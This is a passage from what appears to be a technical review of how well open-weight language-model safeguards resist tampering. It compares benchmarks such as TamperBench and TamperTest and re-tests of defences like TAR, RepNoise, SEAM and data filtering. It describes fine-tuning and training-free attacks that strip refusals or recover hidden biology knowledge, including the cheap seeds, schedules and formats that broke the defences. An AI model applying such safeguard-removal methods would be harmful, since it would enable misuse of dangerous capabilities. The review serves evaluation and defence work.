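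Several of these defences were designed for a weaker attacker, so the testers created a weakened attack with at most 64 training steps and one harmful example in every fifty. They searched for the form of this attack that did the most damage to each undefended model, and tuned two of the defences to resist it. Then they searched again for the most damaging weak and strong attacks on the defended models.

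The tuned Booster defence cut Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 against the weakened attack. No version of either defence brought the harm score of any of the three models below 0.82 against the strong attack, which was low-rank fine-tuning without the weakened attack's restrictions.

The developer of that Qwen3-8B model could truthfully write in its model card that harm after adversarial fine-tuning is 0.07, or that it is at least 0.82. Both figures come from the same laboratory, the same test and a search of the same size, but they describe different attacks. The 0.07 is for someone who mixes a few harmful examples into an otherwise innocent dataset, as a customer of a fine-tuning service might. The 0.82 is for someone who trains on harmful examples alone. It is the relevant figure for an open-weight model, because a person who has downloaded the weights has no need to hide the harmful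 examples.

The weakened attack has the advantage of separating the defences. Booster held Qwen3-8B to 0.07 but the base version of Llama-3-8B only to 0.41, a difference that vanished under the strong attack. An attack powerful enough to represent the real danger pushes every model towards the top of the scale, so the models become hard to tell apart. Testers who want to rank models are therefore tempted to use a milder attack, but the resulting ranking gives little information about what a determined person could do.

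TamperBench's conclusion about defences changed as its attacks grew stronger. In the abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Hossain and colleagues called a method named Triplet "often the most robust and capability-preserving defense". In a later version of the paper, they raised the number of examples in the standard harmful attack from 64 to 1,350, allowed longer training, and concluded that defences of this type largely fail. CRL, which appears to be Triplet under another name, had a worst-case score of 0.87 in that version, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. It still helped a little after harmless fine-tuning, lowering the average from 0.35 to 0.26.

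In a separate experiment, increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the scores of the best trials of one attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from around 0.63 to around 0.70. A TamperBench score therefore needs to be reported with the benchmark's version number. The abstract by Hossain and colleagues on the website of FAR.AI, a research organisation, still presents Triplet as a leading defence. A developer who relied on that abstract would choose a method that proved almost useless against deliberate attack in later tests.

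### The tamper resistance integral

All of these scores describe a model at the end of an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed object that this ignores what happens during the attack. A model that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that becomes unsafe at step 50, even if both end in the same state.

TamperTest therefore pauses the attack every 100 steps to examine the model. Safety is the share of questions the model gets wrong on WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. Capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. At step *t* the tamper resistance score is the product of the two, and the tamper resistance integral adds up that product over the *T* = 500 steps of the attack:

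integral = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(*t*) × Capability(*t*) d*t*.

The published values must be averages over the attack's steps rather than sums, because they all lie between 0 and 1, and a score of 0.3 held for 500 steps would add up to 150.

This formula counts a model that answers every question willingly but wrongly as perfectly safe, so it does not measure refusal itself. The benchmark simulates an attacker who wants to recover dangerous knowledge that a developer has removed, so its results belong with the evidence on models that lack such knowledge. TamperBench tests only safeguards that rely on refusal.

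Multiplying safety by capability means that a model that completely loses one can't make up for it with the other. A model with safety of 0.9 and capability of 0.1 has the same arithmetic mean as a model with 0.5 for both, but the products are 0.09 and 0.25. Dahlgren and Muhamed also explain why they multiply at each step before adding up the results. A model could be perfectly safe but useless for the first half of the attack, then fully capable but completely unsafe for the second half. Its average safety and average capability would both be 0.5, which multiply to 0.25, but the integral would be zero because the model was never safe and capable at the same time.

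To see how the integral treats early and late failure, suppose two models each have a constant capability of 0.6. Each model's safety starts at 0.75, the score that guessing gives on four-option questions, and drops to 0.35 when its safeguard fails. The product of capability and safety is 0.45 before the failure and 0.21 after.

Failure at step 50: (50 × 0.45 + 450 × 0.21) / 500 = 0.234

Failure at step 400: (400 × 0.45 + 100 × 0.21) / 500 = 0.402

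The integral distinguishes the two models, whereas a test at the end of the attack would give both 0.21. Although breaking the second model takes eight times as many steps, its integral is only about 1.7 times as large. An integral of 0.402 also does not show when a model failed, because a model that never failed, with a safety of 0.75 and a capability of 0.536 throughout, would have the same integral.

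Checking every 100 steps gives little detail about the early part of the attack, when many safeguards fail. If the testers join their measurements with straight lines, a model that fails at step 10 and one that fails at step 90 both score 0.234. Failures after step 500 aren't measured, though an attack of that length is short and inexpensive. At $2.50 a GPU-hour, all 500 steps on a model with 8 billion weights cost about 70 cents.

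### A ranking of eleven models

Dahlgren and Muhamed ran four attacks on each of eleven models. Three of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, each with a different defence. One used latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations during training so that it learns to behave safely anyway. Another used representation rerouting, which disrupts the model's internal representations of hazardous knowledge. The third used TAR.

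| Rank | Integral | Model | Added defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.358 | Phi-3 Mini | None |
| 2 | 0.334 | Qwen3 1.7B | None |
| 3 | 0.321 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Latent adversarial training |
| 4 | 0.320 | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | None |
| 5 | 0.316 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | None |
| 6 | 0.297 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Representation rerouting |
| 7 | 0.284 | Qwen3 4B | None |
| 8 | 0.277 | Qwen3 0.6B | None |
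| 9 | 0.212 | Gemma 2 2B | None |
| 10 | 0.194 | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | None |
| 11 | 0.145 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | TAR |

Two models with no special defence ranked highest, and model size made no consistent difference. The paper suggests that Phi-3 may owe its position to its high-quality synthetic training data. Another possible explanation is the scoring formula. If a model has the same accuracy *x* on hazardous biology as on the general tests, its score is *x*(1 − *x*). A model that answers half the questions correctly therefore scores 0.25, while one that answers 80% correctly scores 0.16, so a model can rank lower just by knowing more. Scoring also begins at step 0, before any attack, and most of these models had never had biology knowledge removed, so part of the ranking must reflect how much biology each model already knew.

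The evidence for latent adversarial training is weak for another reason: the defence was applied to Llama 3, but the undefended comparison model was Llama 3.1. The defended model scored 0.321 and the comparison model 0.316. A gap of 0.005 between different starting models can't show that the defence helped.

### Margins of error

TamperTest measures each accuracy on 100 questions. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 0.05 when *p* is 0.5 and *n* is 100, so the 95% margin is about ±0.10. Capability is the average of three tests, which narrows its margin to about ±0.055. For a model with safety of 0.5 and capability of 0.6, the margin on their product is about ±0.065.

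The models ranked second to fifth are within 0.018 of each other, and the gap between first and sixth place is 0.061. Phi-3's lead of 0.213 over the TAR model is far too large for chance in the choice of questions to explain, but chance could explain most of the order in between.

Repeated measurement doesn't help much here, because the testers examined each model six times during each of four attacks but used the same questions every time. If those 100 biology questions happen to suit one model badly, they do so at every check. Dahlgren and Muhamed report that the leading models stayed ahead under all four attacks, which suggests that their lead doesn't depend on the choice of attack, but it could still depend on the choice of questions. Using the same questions for every model does make comparisons more precise. A hard question is often hard for all of them, so the error in the difference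 between two models is smaller than their separate margins would suggest, by an amount that depends on the individual answers. A tester would need about 2,400 questions to reduce the margin of error on a single accuracy score from 0.10 to 0.02.

The details of the attack also make the scores uncertain. When the authors halved the number of examples in each training step, the integral for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 0.314 to 0.292. This change is small compared with the full range of scores, as the authors note, but it would be enough to move the model from fifth place to sixth, below the version with representation rerouting. They checked only this model, so the result can't show whether the others would have moved in the same direction.

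TamperBench has a different statistical problem, because it reports the highest of many measurements. Suppose that 40 trials produce equally harmful models and that each measured score has an independent random error of about 0.02. The highest score will, on average, be about 0.04 above the true value. This bias is as large as the range of worst-case scores among the undefended 7- and 8-billion-weight models. Scoring the highest-scoring model again on fresh prompts would remove the bias with little extra work. After that correction, the finding that all these models fail badly would still hold, but a claim that a model at 0.86 resists tampering better than one at 0.90 might not.

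### Disagreement between tests of harm

Different tests of harmfulness can rank models differently, and using more prompts would not settle which test to use. Hossain and colleagues compared StrongREJECT with other harmfulness tests on models they had altered and found correlations of only 0.54 to 0.71, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. If the scores follow a joint bell curve, two tests would put a random pair of models in the same order a little over two-thirds of the time at a correlation of 0.54 and about three-quarters of the time at 0.71, compared with half the time by chance.

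In an earlier, more encouraging check of 16 altered versions of two closely related Qwen models, StrongREJECT scores closely tracked those from JailbreakBench, another test of harmful compliance. The later comparison covered six models and eight attacks. Tests of harm may agree well within one model family but less well across families, which would make models from different developers harder to compare.

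Two developers could attack their models in the same way and still publish figures that nobody can compare, because each chose a different set of harmful prompts. Some differences between test results are legitimate, since one test may contain more questions about weapons and another more about fraud.

### When an attack ruins the model

TAR did much better in TamperBench than in TamperTest. In TamperBench, the published TAR model's worst-case harm score was 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88, one of the better results for any defence. In TamperTest, it came last of eleven. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which introduced TAR, had reported that it survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

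The two teams may not have tested the same model. TAR's inventors published separate versions for refusal, biology, chemistry and cybersecurity on Hugging Face. Dahlgren and Muhamed used the second biology version, but Hossain and colleagues don't say which one they attacked.

TamperTest's own figures for the TAR model don't quite agree either. The integral is 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. The text also reports an average safety of 0.917 and an average capability of 0.144. Their product is 0.132, but this doesn't show which value is right, because the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. The model ranks last with either value.

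The safety figure is more suspect than the discrepancy. A safety of 0.917 means that the model answered about 8% of the biology questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. A lack of knowledge alone can't explain a score so far below chance. The most likely cause is that the model often failed to give a valid answer. Similarly, before any attack, Hossain and colleagues' TAR model failed to name an answer letter in 22% of its responses to MMLU-Pro. A more lenient grader raised its score only from 0.18 to 0.24, so the model had lost knowledge as well as the ability to follow the format. According to Hugging Face's page on the earlier comparison of 11 attacks, TAR models also often had problems with basic fluency.

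The rankings differ because the two measures define tamper resistance differently. TamperBench counts an attack that ruins the model as a failure and credits the model with resisting it. The integral lowers a ruined model's score because its capability has fallen. Suppose one attacked model is reduced to guessing on every test, with a safety of 0.75 and a capability of 0.25, while another reveals hazardous biology knowledge and remains capable, with a safety of 0.30 and a capability of 0.65. The products of safety and capability are 0.19 and 0.20, so the integral rates the second model slightly higher, although only that model would help an attacker.

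Dahlgren and Muhamed chose this deliberately. Their definition of a tamper-resistant model requires that general abilities suffer as little as possible during fine-tuning. This is reasonable, since people download open-weight models in order to adapt them, and a model that loses its abilities whenever someone trains it is much less useful. But TamperTest measures the loss during harmful fine-tuning, when it hurts the attacker. Harmless fine-tuning would be a fairer test of whether a defence inconveniences honest users. Some defences, such as SDD, even train a model so that malicious fine-tuning degrades its general abilities. If SDD worked as intended, it would do well in TamperBench and badly in TamperTest.

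Rosati and colleagues define resistance without considering general ability. They count the training steps until the model's expected error on the attacker's own data falls to a chosen level, and treat resistance as infinite if that never happens. The table applies all three ideas to the two models from the worked example and to a third that collapses at step 50 without the attack ever extracting its knowledge.

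| Imaginary model | Harm after 500 steps, with a utility limit | Integral | Steps until the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard fails at step 50 | Attack succeeds | 0.234 | 50 |
| Safeguard fails at step 400 | Attack succeeds | 0.402 | 400 |
| Model collapses at step 50 | Attack fails | 0.214 | Never |

The model that collapses is the most resistant of the three by harm score and step count, but the least resistant by the integral. Its developer would have a strong incentive to publish the harm score or the step count instead of the integral.

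## Defences re-tested by other researchers

Most figures for tamper resistance come from the people who invented the defence. Attacks by other researchers on the same model can make those figures more or less credible. TAR is a useful example of this because at least five other groups have attacked models defended with it, and its inventors have revised their claims.

### How TAR rehearses attacks

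*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, describes a defence in two stages. The first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, for instance by scrambling its internal representations of text on a hazardous subject. This safeguard breaks easily on its own. It lowered a Llama model's accuracy on hazardous-biology questions to 27%, but attacks raised it back to 62% on average.

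The second stage rehearses attacks. In each of 750 rounds, the developer simulates a fine-tuning attack of 64 steps, checks how well the safeguard held at points along the way, and adjusts the original weights so that the attack would achieve less. If θ stands for the weights, the training looks for the θ that minimises

λ₁ × (average of *R*(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks) + λ₂ × *K*(θ).

*R* penalises the model for how well the attack worked, *K* penalises it for losing ordinary abilities, and the two λs set the balance between them. Calculating exactly how a change in the original weights would alter the outcome of 64 further steps takes too much computing. TAR approximates this by calculating which change would improve the attacked copy and applying that change to the original.

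The choice of *R* mattered a great deal. An older approach penalised the model whenever the attacker's prediction error was low, but the error rose sharply only for the first few steps of an attack and stayed low afterwards. TAR instead rewarded high entropy, which means that the attacked model spreads its predictions almost evenly over all possible words. With this reward, the disruption lasted through the whole simulated attack.

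According to *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024), the first release of the paper claimed resistance to 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The revised version claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" and reports up to 26 attacks, which run for 500 steps by default. Across those 26 attacks, the defended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 35% on hazardous-biology questions, compared with 61% for the best rival defence in the main comparison. The undefended model scored 70.5%, and guessing would score 25%. The defended model's chemistry and cybersecurity results were even closer to guessing.

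TAR also reduced the model's general ability. Accuracy on questions outside the restricted subject fell by 10.6 percentage points on average, and by 12.6 points for the biology version.

TAR did much less to protect refusals. In its inventors' own tests, the refusal version complied with 64% of harmful requests, averaged over five fine-tuning attacks, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Its score for conversation fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. TAR was therefore mainly a way of hiding knowledge, and its headline result, which comes from a different experiment, is not evidence about refusals.

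The paper also shows that the result depended heavily on which attacks were rehearsed in training. One kind of attack had broken early versions of TAR. Adding a short form of it to the training lowered the model's score on the biology questions after that attack from 59% to 30%, and lowered the average over all 26 attacks from 45% to 35%. Developers can evidently patch a weakness they know about, but the 59% score gives some idea of how the model would fare against an attack that nobody had thought to rehearse.

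### Five runs instead of one

Xiangyu Qi, who led the 2023 study that removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for twenty cents, also led the re-test. Qi's group attacked TAR's biology models and a second defence, RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal representations of harmful questions and answers towards random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that a defended model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

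The original RepNoise test presented the training examples in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues first repeated it with the same model, code, data and scoring, but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. For two of the three versions of the attack, the most harmful of the five results was about as bad as the undefended model's.

TAR failed in the same way. Its developers had reported that two of their attacks did not restore any accuracy on the biology questions and that a third brought it back to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each of these attacks five times, and the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

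The original results all lay within the range of the new runs, so none was false, but each was a single draw from a wide distribution. An attack that works one time in three will fail a single test two times out of three. Even five failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 45%, with 95% confidence. An attacker can repeat the attack and keep the copy of the model on which it worked.

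TAR's developers confirmed the variation and traced it partly to a software bug. Their code had not been applying the random seeds they set, so the test attacks used data orders that had already been used in the model's training. After they fixed this, results at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the data, but resistance over the first 500 steps stayed consistent in nearly all of their attacks. They had originally claimed resistance for 5,000 steps, so the remaining claim covered a tenth as many steps, and only the kinds of attack they had run themselves.

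### Training settings and prompt format

Qi and colleagues next replaced each paper's custom training program with a standard one and kept the settings the same. The attacks became more reliable, and RepNoise's model was as vulnerable as the undefended one. They then made a modest change to the training schedule, and an attack on TAR that had been erratic consistently recovered most of the hidden knowledge.

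They also found that the model's error rose sharply in the first few steps of the original attacks, and the oversized updates that followed probably ruined the model. TAR therefore seems to have relied partly on making fine-tuning unstable, much like the older approach that its inventors had rejected. A defence of this kind stops working once the attacker keeps training stable, which takes no extra steps or money.

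The format of the test questions mattered too. The first published TAR biology model scored about 25% on the standard test, no better than guessing. Qi and colleagues put the questions in the chat format that the model normally receives and graded its full answers instead of its first letter. The model then scored above 45% without any tampering. TAR's inventors had meanwhile found biology text in the data meant to preserve harmless abilities. They removed it and released a second version, which didn't have this weakness.

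The second TAR version had a different problem. It often produced gibberish in reply to harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is high when another language model gives the text a low probability. Perplexity was 3.8 for the undefended model and 16.4 for this version. Other abilities also declined in both versions.

| Test, before any attack (%) | Undefended model | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
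|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful answers (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Harmful answers (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

TAR's developers had measured the loss of ability mainly with MMLU, where the score fell by about ten points. That drop suggests a somewhat weaker model, but the mathematics score shows that the model had become nearly useless for some ordinary purposes. The last two rows show the most troubling result for refusals. The defence was meant to hide knowledge of biology, but it made the model more willing to answer other kinds of harmful requests, even before anybody attacked it. Qi and colleagues suggest that the extra training may have eroded the model's existing refusals.

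### Averages and threat models

TAR's headline figure was strong partly because it was an average across attacks. Of the 28 attacks in the first release, 20 were variations on the same fine-tuning approach with the same data. Only two used low-rank adaptation, and those two largely broke the defence. The original paper reported this, but its main result was the mean, which two failures out of 28 barely change. An attacker would choose one of the two attacks that work.

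Qi and colleagues recommend that developers say exactly which attacker a defence is meant to stop. They point to household safes, where a TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but does not cover other tools or longer attempts. An equivalent statement for an AI model would list the kinds of modification the defence is meant to withstand. Testers would then search that whole range, design attacks against the particular defence, repeat them with different seeds, and measure harm and lost ability in more than one way.

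This advice leaves room for modest claims. A defence that only keeps refusals in place while an honest company fine-tunes the model on its own records would still be useful, provided its developer claims no more than that. But a defence can fail even within its stated scope. Qi and colleagues chose TAR and RepNoise because both papers clearly defined their attackers and what would count as failure, and both defences failed against attacks that stayed within those definitions.

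### Claimed and confirmed resistance

Casper and colleagues see the same pattern across the field, based on about a dozen studies that include the re-tests by Qi's group and by Che and colleagues. Researchers claim that their defences withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but tests have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps. This is true even of methods designed to resist tampering. The few that last longer tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency, as TAR did.

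The re-test results don't provide a standard correction for self-reported figures, such as dividing each by ten, because the units differ. At 32 examples a step, 10,000 examples make about 310 steps, so a claim of "10,000 examples" and a re-test result of "several hundred steps" could describe the same amount of training.

Comparisons within a single defence are more informative, but they show no constant ratio either. RepNoise was claimed to withstand fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples, but Qi and colleagues largely restored harmful answers with 100 harmless ones, a hundredfold drop in the number of examples. The attacks that defeated TAR ran for 1,000 steps, far fewer than the 5,000 it was claimed to withstand, and succeeded because they used a different seed or schedule.

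A self-reported figure is thus best read as a record of which attacks failed, under which conditions and how many times. It does not establish the minimum effort needed to remove the safeguard, because an untried attack might succeed with less. The inventors of a defence are unlikely to find such an attack, because they tend to test with attacks resembling those they trained against and have usually fixed the weaknesses they found.

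The published re-tests may overstate how often defences fail. Researchers have more reason to write up a defence they broke than one they failed to break, and they may choose defences that look easy to break. So a defence that nobody has re-tested could be better than this record suggests, but a developer who wants to put its figure in a model card cannot tell whether it is.

### Attacks that need no training

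TAR and RepNoise were designed to withstand fine-tuning, and their developers tested them against it. In two 2026 papers, other researchers tested defences of this type against kinds of tampering that require fewer resources.

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR and SEAM on models with 1 to 8 billion weights, this time using the defences to protect refusals. SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. The attacks were already well known and involve no training. They only alter how the finished model processes a request or begins its answer. According to the paper's summary, success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

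The two defences had very different results within that range. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered before and after the more effective of the two attacks.

| Set of harmful requests | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

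SEAM gave almost no protection on two of the three sets, because it works by making harmful training backfire and these attacks involve no training. TAR held up much better, but it is hard to say by how much, since Kuo and colleagues give its HarmBench result as 33% in one place and 77% in another, apparently for the same search. The TAR model also answered 29% of the HarmBench requests before any attack, which is inconsistent with the summary's "below 10%".

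Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 variants of the attack on the 8-billion-weight model and counted a request as answered if any variant succeeded, which favours the attacker. When they used only the ten variants that had worked best on a separate set of requests, they kept about 85% of the full success rate on average. A single variant picked at random did little against SEAM. The high success rates therefore depend on some searching, but the search is short and includes no fine-tuning.

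*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, supports the same conclusion with a wider range of models. It tested Qwen3.5-9B, SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, whose developers built safety into its pretraining, and a Llama model with one billion weights and a self-destructive safeguard. Attacks that required no training substantially increased harmful responses. The paper recommends that developers test a model before release at the level of its prompts, internal representations and weights.

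These results reveal a problem with measuring resistance in examples or fine-tuning steps. An attack without training uses neither, so a developer could report in a model card that refusals survived 5,000 steps even though a user could remove them with none. GPU-hours would at least measure the computation the attack used. Kuo and colleagues propose a countermeasure that lowers the success of such attacks by 10% to 20%. This figure, too, comes from the defence's inventors, and no one should rely on it until other researchers have attacked the defence.

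### Models that never learned the material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues instead removed material on hazardous biology from the training data. They left TAR out of their comparisons because it was expensive and delicate to train and had done poorly in earlier re-tests.

Their filter had two stages. The first selected documents that contained at least two terms from a list, and the second used a small language model to classify whether each of those documents was actually about the hazardous subject. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every document selected in the first, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

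O'Brien and colleagues then trained filtered and unfiltered models of the same design on the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens. After attacking a filtered model, they could compare it with a nearly identical model that had learned the filtered-out material. Tests of other defences usually lack such a model.

The longest attacks used about 300 million tokens over 10,000 steps, and O'Brien and colleagues averaged the results of four runs. O'Brien writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that the filtered models' scores can improve but remain well below those of the unfiltered model. The group calls a model tamper-resistant if it still scores below the unfiltered one after the attack. They distinguish this from robustness to any amount of good data, which they don't expect filtering to provide.

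The group stopped training once the unfiltered model answered about half of the standard hazardous-biology questions correctly, a fairly low baseline given that random guessing would get a quarter right. The comparison therefore covered a narrow range of scores and used models weaker than others of their size.

The difference between filtering and the other defences was clearer after harmless fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues had argued that training on unrelated text can't restore knowledge a model has truly lost. RepNoise failed that test, and so did TAR when they trained it on the harmless text it was supposed to preserve. O'Brien's filtered models passed, because their biology scores didn't change after fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles. Models defended with circuit breaking, which disrupts internal representations after pretraining, quickly lost their protection under the same fine-tuning.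 The test isn't decisive, because TAR had also passed when its developers ran a version with economics texts.

Filtering fails when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without its summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, since it interferes with how a model uses such material. Every combination of defences failed against fine-tuning followed by questions with the summary attached.

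### Later tests of filtering

Rosati and colleagues challenged these results most directly, showing that a different attack could erase the filtered models' measured advantage. Other groups have tested filtering on their own models, and the resistance they found varies greatly.

Glarou and Jaggi's filtered medical model caught up with an unfiltered one after 0.1 million tokens, while the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues hadn't caught up after 300 million, about 3,000 times as many. The models differ in size, but the difference in how the studies measured performance probably explains more of the gap. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the wording of medical papers, which a model can get better at by picking up their style, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked questions with right and wrong answers. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the most efficient training settings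 separately for each model they attacked.

The advantage of filtering over other methods also varies. O'Brien and colleagues put it at more than tenfold. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compared filtering with unlearning, which suppresses knowledge after pretraining. In a model with 1.8 billion weights, an attack took only 1.5 times as much effort after filtering out whole documents as it did after unlearning, and 13 times as much after filtering out individual words and word fragments. The advantage of both kinds of filtering over unlearning grew with model size.

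Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and measured how much fine-tuning on the removed sequences was needed to restore the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, this took 12 to 20 GPU-hours, or $47 to $79, and at least 30 times the computing needed for the model with 150 million weights. They still conclude that filtering is not durable against someone who has the relevant data and a modest budget.

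The same paper shows how a resistance figure can change meaning as others repeat it. Maiwald and colleagues estimate from O'Brien's running times that one of the attacks on the filtered language models took nearly 10 GPU-hours and cost about $50. They describe this as enough to recover the lost performance, but O'Brien's models still performed well below the unfiltered one when the attack ended. Full recovery could cost slightly more or many times more, so a reader who takes $50 as the cost of success would underestimate the defence.

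### Whether figures for missing knowledge last longer

Figures for missing knowledge will probably be more stable than figures for refusal removal, because the attacker has to find facts that the model has never seen, whatever training schedule or random seed they use. A better method can suddenly reduce the effort of removing refusals to almost nothing, as Kuo's attacks on SEAM show.

A model can score low on a knowledge test because it never acquired the knowledge or because it was trained to conceal it. TAR's headline figures also concerned hazardous biology, and they proved as fragile as figures for refusals. The first TAR model even revealed some of its knowledge when the questions came in another format. A developer who reports a low score should therefore also say how the model was made to score low.

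Published results don't yet show that figures for filtered models last. Rosati's result is evidence against this, and Glarou and Jaggi's figure and O'Brien's differ by a factor of 3,000, which shows how strongly such figures depend on the subject and the measure. There have also been far fewer attempts to break filtering than to break refusals. The figures are expected to last mostly because the missing data is hard to obtain, but somebody could publish it, which would make every model that lacked that knowledge easier to attack.

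## Tests of what a model can do once its refusals are gone

Most of the costs reported so far for removing a model's refusals fall between a few cents and a few thousand dollars. A developer could therefore assume that someone will remove them, and measure what the model can do afterwards. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025, as did Thinking Machines Lab, which also sells a fine-tuning service, with its Inkling models in 2026.

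### The argument from cheap removal

The reasoning fits in a rough formula:

expected harm ≈ *n*(*C*) × *D*.

Here *C* is the cost of removing the refusals, *n*(*C*) is the number of people who would pay it to misuse the model, and *D* is the average harm each of them could then do. Suppose it costs $12 to remove one model's refusals and $120 to remove another's. Anyone planning a serious attack can afford either, so *n* is nearly the same for both. But *D* could be far larger for the $120 model if it can correct a virologist's mistakes while the $12 model gets basic biology wrong. Someone who ranked the two by cost would then wrongly conclude that the $12 model is more dangerous.

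The argument fails if a defence makes removal very expensive, since a cost of a million dollars would deter most people. It also applies only to harms that take unusual ability. Nearly any model can write a convincing scam email, so for fraud *D* hardly varies between models, and all of them would score as about equally dangerous on a test of remaining ability. Biological weapons and computer hacking require much more ability, and the published studies concentrate on them.

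### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, proposed a measure that anyone with enough hardware can apply to an open-weight model. Ideally they would have put realistic dangerous questions to each model and checked the replies against experts' answers. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be a security risk. Instead they measure willingness and knowledge separately and multiply the two:

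effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy.

For biology, the compliance rate is the share of 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons that the model answers instead of refusing. Accuracy is the model's score on WMDP-bio, the multiple-choice test that TamperTest also uses. The safety gap is the effective dangerous capability of the model without its refusals minus that of the model as released.

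Most of the multiple-choice questions are harmless, so models seldom refuse them. The testers also record whichever of A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its first word, which gives them an answer even when the model would have written a refusal.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and five Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They removed refusals by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples or by editing the weights without any training. Among the Llama models, accuracy in biology rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing refusals hardly changed it. Most of the released models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%.

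These rounded figures are enough to estimate how the gap grows, assuming every altered model complies 95% of the time and every released model complies 5% of the time.

Smallest Llama: 0.95 × 0.55 − 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.50

Largest Llama: 0.95 × 0.85 − 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.77

The gap grows by about half. That probably understates the difference in knowledge, because a model that guessed every answer would get 25% right. The largest model's accuracy above that baseline is twice the smallest's. The Qwen models followed the same pattern, though Dombrowski and colleagues caution that two families are too few to show it is general.

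Before tampering, the effective dangerous capability of the Llama models was roughly constant across sizes, because the larger ones knew more but also refused more reliably. Anyone who tested only the released versions would have had little reason to worry more about the largest model than the smallest.

Subtracting the released model's score from the altered model's score adds little and can mislead. Released models mostly score close to zero, so the gap is nearly the same as the altered model's score. The exception is Llama-3.3-70B, which complied much more often than related models before alteration. That narrows its gap without making it safer, and a model whose developer had never trained it to refuse would have almost no gap. The altered model's score is more useful for a decision about release.

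Multiplying compliance by accuracy also hides how much each contributed to the score. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, multiplies the share of queries a model answers by the severity of its answers. GPT-3.5, which answered everything, scored 69.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro withheld 10.5% of its answers but wrote more severe ones, and scored 69.0. In the safety-gap formula, a model with 95% compliance and 55% accuracy scores 0.52, the same as one with 61% compliance and 85% accuracy. The more knowledgeable model is surely more dangerous, since an attacker can rephrase a refused question or fine-tune a little longer, but can't easily supply missing knowledge. Publishing both factors would be better than publishing their product.

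A model's measured ability depends on how testers remove its refusals. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, while editing the weights directly made almost no difference. This loss did not appear in the multiple-choice scores. The largest Llama was tested least thoroughly because eight H100 processors were not enough to run the toolkit on it. Dombrowski and colleagues instead fine-tuned a compressed copy separately and could not try the direct edit.

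### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues assumed a far stronger attacker, with expertise in machine learning, good training infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. Even one million dollars is about 200 times the highest estimate in the earlier table of attack costs. This attacker can't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but can train it substantially further.

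OpenAI's method, called malicious fine-tuning, has two parts. The first removes refusals. It brought the refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero while preserving general ability. The second trains the model to be as capable as possible in either biology, where it can use a web browser, or cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release the altered models.

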